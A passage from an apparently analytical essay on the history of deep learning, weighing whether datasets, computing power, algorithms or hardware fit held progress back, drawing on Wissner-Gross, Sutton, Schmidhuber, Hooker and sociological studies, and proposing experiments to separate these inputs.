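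| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The averages agree with the published figures of about 18 years and less than three years. Wissner-Gross infers that good algorithms often sit unused in the literature until a large, high-quality dataset becomes available.

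The comparison leaves out hardware. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, estimates that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. At that rate, it becomes about 4,300 times cheaper in 18.2 years, but only 3.4 times cheaper in 2.7 years. If an algorithm is 18 years older than the dataset it needed, computing also became much cheaper in those years, so the algorithm's age can't show whether data or hardware was the limit.

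Speech recognition researchers probably waited longer for fast enough chips than for data. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that IBM trained its early statistical system partly on 100 million words of legal documents from an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. For chess, Sutton credits massive search on special hardware in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) and says that learning played little part, while Wissner-Gross treats a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games as Deep Blue's key dataset.

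Wissner-Gross also dates algorithms and datasets by different rules. Five of the six advances used a variant of the algorithm listed, but Wissner-Gross gives the age of the original. GoogLeNet's algorithm therefore counts as 25 years old, though no one in 1989 could have trained its 22 layers. Watson's text collection counts as one year old because IBM had updated it the year before, although one of its sources, Wikipedia, had existed since 2001.

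A dataset may also be young because researchers gathered it when success was already near. Google gathered its translation text in the year of its breakthrough, presumably because it already had a program that could use it. By the same rule, GPT-2's dataset would have an age of zero, even though Google had trained a language model on web text in 2007. The Atari "dataset" was software for playing early home video games. Haigh notes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) that such games score the player automatically, so the program needs no hand-labelled examples. It generates its own examples by playing, and with more compute it can generate more. ImageNet supports the hypothesis much better, because Li built it when colleagues doubted that any algorithm could benefit from it.

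Finally, six chosen successes can't show how often a new dataset leads to an advance. The 100 million tagged Flickr photographs brought no substantial improvement at first. Some successes combined old data with new methods or chips. Cireşan and colleagues set their 2010 record on digits that researchers had used for over a decade, and ResNet, with its new shortcut connections, was trained on photographs that were about five years old.

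Wissner-Gross suggested that, given the right datasets, the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might already be enough for machines to pass human examinations within a few years. Language models later learned to pass examinations, but they used the Transformer, which Google's researchers published in 2017.

Jack Morris makes a similar case for language models in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025). He lists four breakthroughs and argues that each let developers use a new source of data at scale:

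- Deep networks learned from ImageNet.
- Transformers learned from the text of the web.
- Chatbots learned from people's ratings of their answers.
- Reasoning models learned from verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer.

Morris thinks the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s. But a source can be available long before it is first used at scale. Web text and compilers had been around for years before a change in the method of learning let language models learn much from them. ImageNet and the ratings fit Morris's argument better, because someone had to create them.

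Morris adds that if no one had invented the Transformer, researchers might have found another architecture that worked as well. He cites an experiment in which a team spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text as an LSTM does. After hundreds of changes, the model performed about as well as a Transformer trained on the same data. Morris infers that a dataset sets an upper limit on what any model can learn from it.

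The experiment suggests that the Transformer had possible substitutes. But the year of adjustments was algorithmic work, so the experiment hardly shows that algorithms don't matter. Two architectures that perform equally well at one size may also differ at a larger one, as the LSTM and the Transformer did. Equal performance also doesn't prove that either model had learned all it could from its data. OpenAI's Transformer, for instance, did better than an LSTM trained on the same books.

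### Computing power

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers add their own knowledge of chess or speech because it helps within a single project, but over a longer period compute becomes far cheaper, and search and learning overtake the hand-built systems. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

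The argument depends on the time span. At Schmidhuber's rate, compute becomes about four times cheaper during a three-year project and 10,000 times cheaper in 20 years. Compute can therefore account for most of the progress over two decades even if another input was binding in most individual years.

AlexNet beat hand-designed features, which fits Sutton's pattern well. Other episodes show that compute alone was not enough. Google's huge network of 2012 did worse than AlexNet, and plain networks got worse with more layers. Sutton's wording allows for this, since he writes that speech recognition improved when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", and the means was an algorithm. He also grants that modern vision networks keep convolution, which builds in some human knowledge about images.

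In a section of his history called "It's the Hardware, Stupid!", Schmidhuber argues that the recent successes of older algorithms would have been impossible without better hardware. He dates the first deep learning to 1965, backpropagation to 1970, convolutional networks to 1979 and a form of the Transformer to 1991. If the ideas were complete that early, slow chips are the obvious explanation for the delay.

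But this treats an early version of an idea as equivalent to the later one. The 1991 design used a simplified form of attention, and Schmidhuber himself says that standard Transformers add a projection and the softmax function. Only an experiment can show how much those additions matter. He also writes that compute had to become 1,000 times cheaper after 2001 before LSTMs could run Google Translate in 2016. His general trend gives the same figure for 15 years, so the figure doesn't measure how much compute the translator needed.

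Schmidhuber acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest, because he regards his team's work as the basis of the most cited networks. The conflict matters here because the more complete his team's ideas were in 1991, the more of the later progress must have come from hardware.

### The fit between ideas and chips

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost to other approaches for decades. Ordinary processors work through instructions largely in sequence and fetch data through a narrow channel to memory, so they are slow at multiplying the large matrices that neural networks use. Most of the AI machines that companies and governments built in the 1980s suited LISP and Prolog, two programming languages for logical rules. GPUs, which were designed for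 video games, happened to suit neural networks.

In Hooker's most striking example, Coates and colleagues replaced Google's 16,000 processor cores with twelve GPUs. Hooker incorrectly gives the number as four.

Evidence from Bell Labs makes the binding input harder to identify. *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) describes ANNA, a chip LeCun's group built for convolutional networks. It ran them about 500 times faster than the best workstations of the time and read postal codes about as accurately. Even so, interest in neural networks faded in the mid-1990s, and the company chose software on more ordinary chips for its products. The speedup was for running a network, though, and training even a simple one on a workstation could take weeks.

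LeCun blames the failure of such chips partly on their inflexibility, and thinks GPUs succeeded because they were common, programmable and well supported by software. Hooker likewise describes software lotteries, in which the lack of a convenient programming language held neural networks back. In both accounts, the scarce input was usable computing power, which depends on software as well as speed.

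One objection to Hooker is that luck may have had little to do with deep learning's success. Brains and artificial networks run on very different hardware, yet both seem to learn largely by predicting what they will sense or read next. Perhaps the same few principles work on any suitable machine, and the hardware only affects how engineers apply them. The design of GPUs also follows from physical limits on chips as well as from the history of video games. If this is right, deep learning would have won eventually. It would still have had to wait for suitable chips, so the objection concerns whether deep learning deserved to win rather than what delayed it.

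On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind write that, by Sutton's reasoning, deep learning won fairly because it gave better results on bigger hardware. But they also describe a feedback loop in which chips favour certain algorithms, those algorithms become dominant, and companies then design the next chips for them. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs. Nobody knows how good capsule networks would be if chip makers had designed for them, and Hooker admits that it is "hard to model the counterfactual".

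### What historians and sociologists ask

Practitioners usually want to know what to invest in next. Wissner-Gross and Morris recommend new datasets, Sutton recommends general methods, and Hooker wants to make it cheaper to try unusual combinations of hardware and software. Historians and sociologists more often ask how a research community changed its mind.

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *La revanche des neurones* ("The revenge of the neurons"), combined citation maps with interviews of three French computer scientists. They argue that neural networks returned because their supporters won a long controversy by changing what researchers expected of a learning machine, not because one scientific model proved more valid than another.

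Part of the dispute was about convexity. A convex error function has a single valley, so it has no poor local minima. Support vector machines have this property, unlike deep networks, which critics dismissed as a knack with no theory behind it. After the machine-learning conference NIPS rejected their papers in 2007, LeCun and his allies bused participants to a separate session at a Vancouver hotel. LeCun argued there that if a method works without a theoretical guarantee, the theory is inadequate.

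Support vector machines did very well on small datasets, so the usual tests favoured them. The much larger datasets from the web and industry favoured deep networks. More data therefore changed how researchers judged rival methods, as well as giving the networks more to learn from. Cardon and colleagues add that the growth from 9,298 digits to 14 million photographs made sense only because computing power was also growing exponentially. They do not rank data and computing power by importance.

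In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, the sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) come closer to naming a cause. Using interviews, archives and publication data, they trace deep learning's rise to the late 1980s, when the US government, disappointed with earlier AI research, pushed the field towards benchmarks. Benchmarks score every method on the same data, so progress was easy to see even for people who disagreed about theory. They also rewarded accuracy above everything else, including whether anyone could explain a system's answers.

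Koch and Peterson say that deep learning took over because it benefited uniquely from large datasets and faster computing, "not because of any major intellectual advancement". This is hard to reconcile with the experiments on residual connections and the Transformer, where changing the architecture made a large difference on the same data. Perhaps they would not call adding a layer's input to its output a major intellectual advance, but a small idea can still be the limiting input.

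Haigh writes that backpropagation relied on vast amounts of both computer power and training data, but he doesn't say which was scarcer. He is more interested in who did the work, noting that the revival took place mostly outside the leading American AI departments, in groups in Toronto, New York, Montreal and Lugano. In his later column, he asks why researchers who had long avoided the label "artificial intelligence" began to use it again.

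None of these studies estimates what one more unit of data or compute would have achieved. They do identify a factor that experiments on old networks leave out, which is whether reviewers, funders and students would have accepted a good result. LeCun's rejected paper of 2011 suggests that reviewers, at least, sometimes would not have.

### Why the inputs are hard to separate

Several of the general accounts can seem convincing at once because deep learning needs all of its inputs. Hooker cites the Anna Karenina principle, by which an undertaking fails if any one of several necessary things is missing. Suppose that AlexNet would have failed if it had lacked ImageNet, GPUs or a suitable network. One could then credit each of the three with the entire success, for a total of 300%. A Shapley value would give each a third of the credit, but only by convention.

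Statistics can't easily separate inputs that grew together. Suppose that a measure of progress, P, depends on the year t and on compute C:

P = a·t + b·ln C,

where a is the yearly contribution of better algorithms and b is the effect of compute. If compute grows at a steady rate g, then ln C = g·t plus a constant, and

P = (a + b·g)·t + a constant.

The data determine only the sum a + b·g. For example, if compute doubles every six months, g is 1.39. If P rises by 2 a year, the data fit b = 1 and a = 0.61, which makes compute responsible for 69% of the progress. They fit b = 0.5 and a = 1.31 equally well, which makes compute responsible for 35%.

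Researchers can do better only by using models that were unusually large or small for their year, which introduces the selection bias Whitfill described. The feedback loop between chips and algorithms makes the problem worse. For example, the Transformer counts as an algorithm, but part of its advantage is that it keeps a GPU busy, so its value depended on the chips companies already had.

Unpublished failures, such as those with deep networks before 2006, are also missing from the record. One computer scientist recalled in an interview with Cardon and colleagues that about five laboratories in the world knew how to make such networks work, and that his own could not. The papers alone don't show whether many groups tried and failed with adequate data and machines, which would mean know-how was scarcer than the papers suggest, or whether few groups were willing to try.

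Memory is also unreliable. In 2018 the same man recalled that AlexNet's closest rivals in the 2012 ImageNet contest had error rates of about 27% and that AlexNet had 100 million weights. The official runner-up's error rate was 26.2%, and AlexNet had 60 million weights. He correctly remembered that AlexNet won by about ten points. Historians can check numbers like these against published results, but not a recollection of why a laboratory gave up on an idea.

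Many witnesses also have reputations at stake. LeCun credits the revival to better methods, larger datasets, cheap GPUs and open-source software, and he had worked on both the methods and the software. His account is more believable where it goes against his interests, as when he says that his group's chips failed. Hinton's view that data and compute were the main shortages is more believable for the same reason.

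Even a perfect historical record would not identify a single limiting input for each year, because different fields had different limits. Deep networks became the leading method in speech recognition before image recognition, and LeCun writes that they became dominant in language processing only much later. In 2017, image networks needed more photographs, while language models needed a better architecture.

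### Experiments that would reduce the doubt

The most useful experiment would vary all the inputs together. For 2006 to 2012, a team could test two levels of data (CIFAR-10 or ImageNet), two levels of compute (a week on one 2006 processor or AlexNet's full run) and two sets of methods (sigmoid units with the old starting weights, or rectified units with dropout). Training networks with all eight combinations would show which inputs helped alone and which helped only together. At the speed estimated earlier for DeepSeek's chips, AlexNet's full run would take less than half an hour on one chip. Even a hundred trial runs per combination, to find good settings, would cost less than $1,000.

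Another experiment would be to train old architectures at a modern scale. A run a thousand times larger than the largest in the LSTM comparison by Gundlach and colleagues would cost about $170 at $2 per GPU-hour, or $1,700 if the LSTM used the chip only a tenth as efficiently. A fair test would need many such runs to find good settings. If the Transformer's advantage stopped growing at larger scales, the case that architecture was what limited language models in 2017 would be weaker. Training Schmidhuber's 1991 design next to a standard Transformer would test his claim that the main ideas were already in place.

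The reverse experiment would train new architectures on old data. A team could give a modern image network only the 9,000 photographs of Caltech 101 and a 2006 workstation's computing power. The missing input was algorithms if the network easily beat the programs of 2006, or labelled data if it memorised the photographs and failed on new ones. Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 digit network was a small experiment of this kind. The team would have to avoid pre-training and any settings found with larger datasets, since both would bring in modern data indirectly.

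Wissner-Gross's hypothesis needs a forward-looking test. Someone could list every large dataset released in a given year, before anyone knows which will matter, and count how many lead to a major advance within three years. They could do the same for new chips and architectures. These lists would include the failures that his six cases leave out.

Old grant applications, equipment budgets and records of abandoned experiments would help answer the questions about cost and hindsight that re-runs leave open. A rejected request for more machines or labels would show what a laboratory believed it lacked before anyone knew which approach would succeed.
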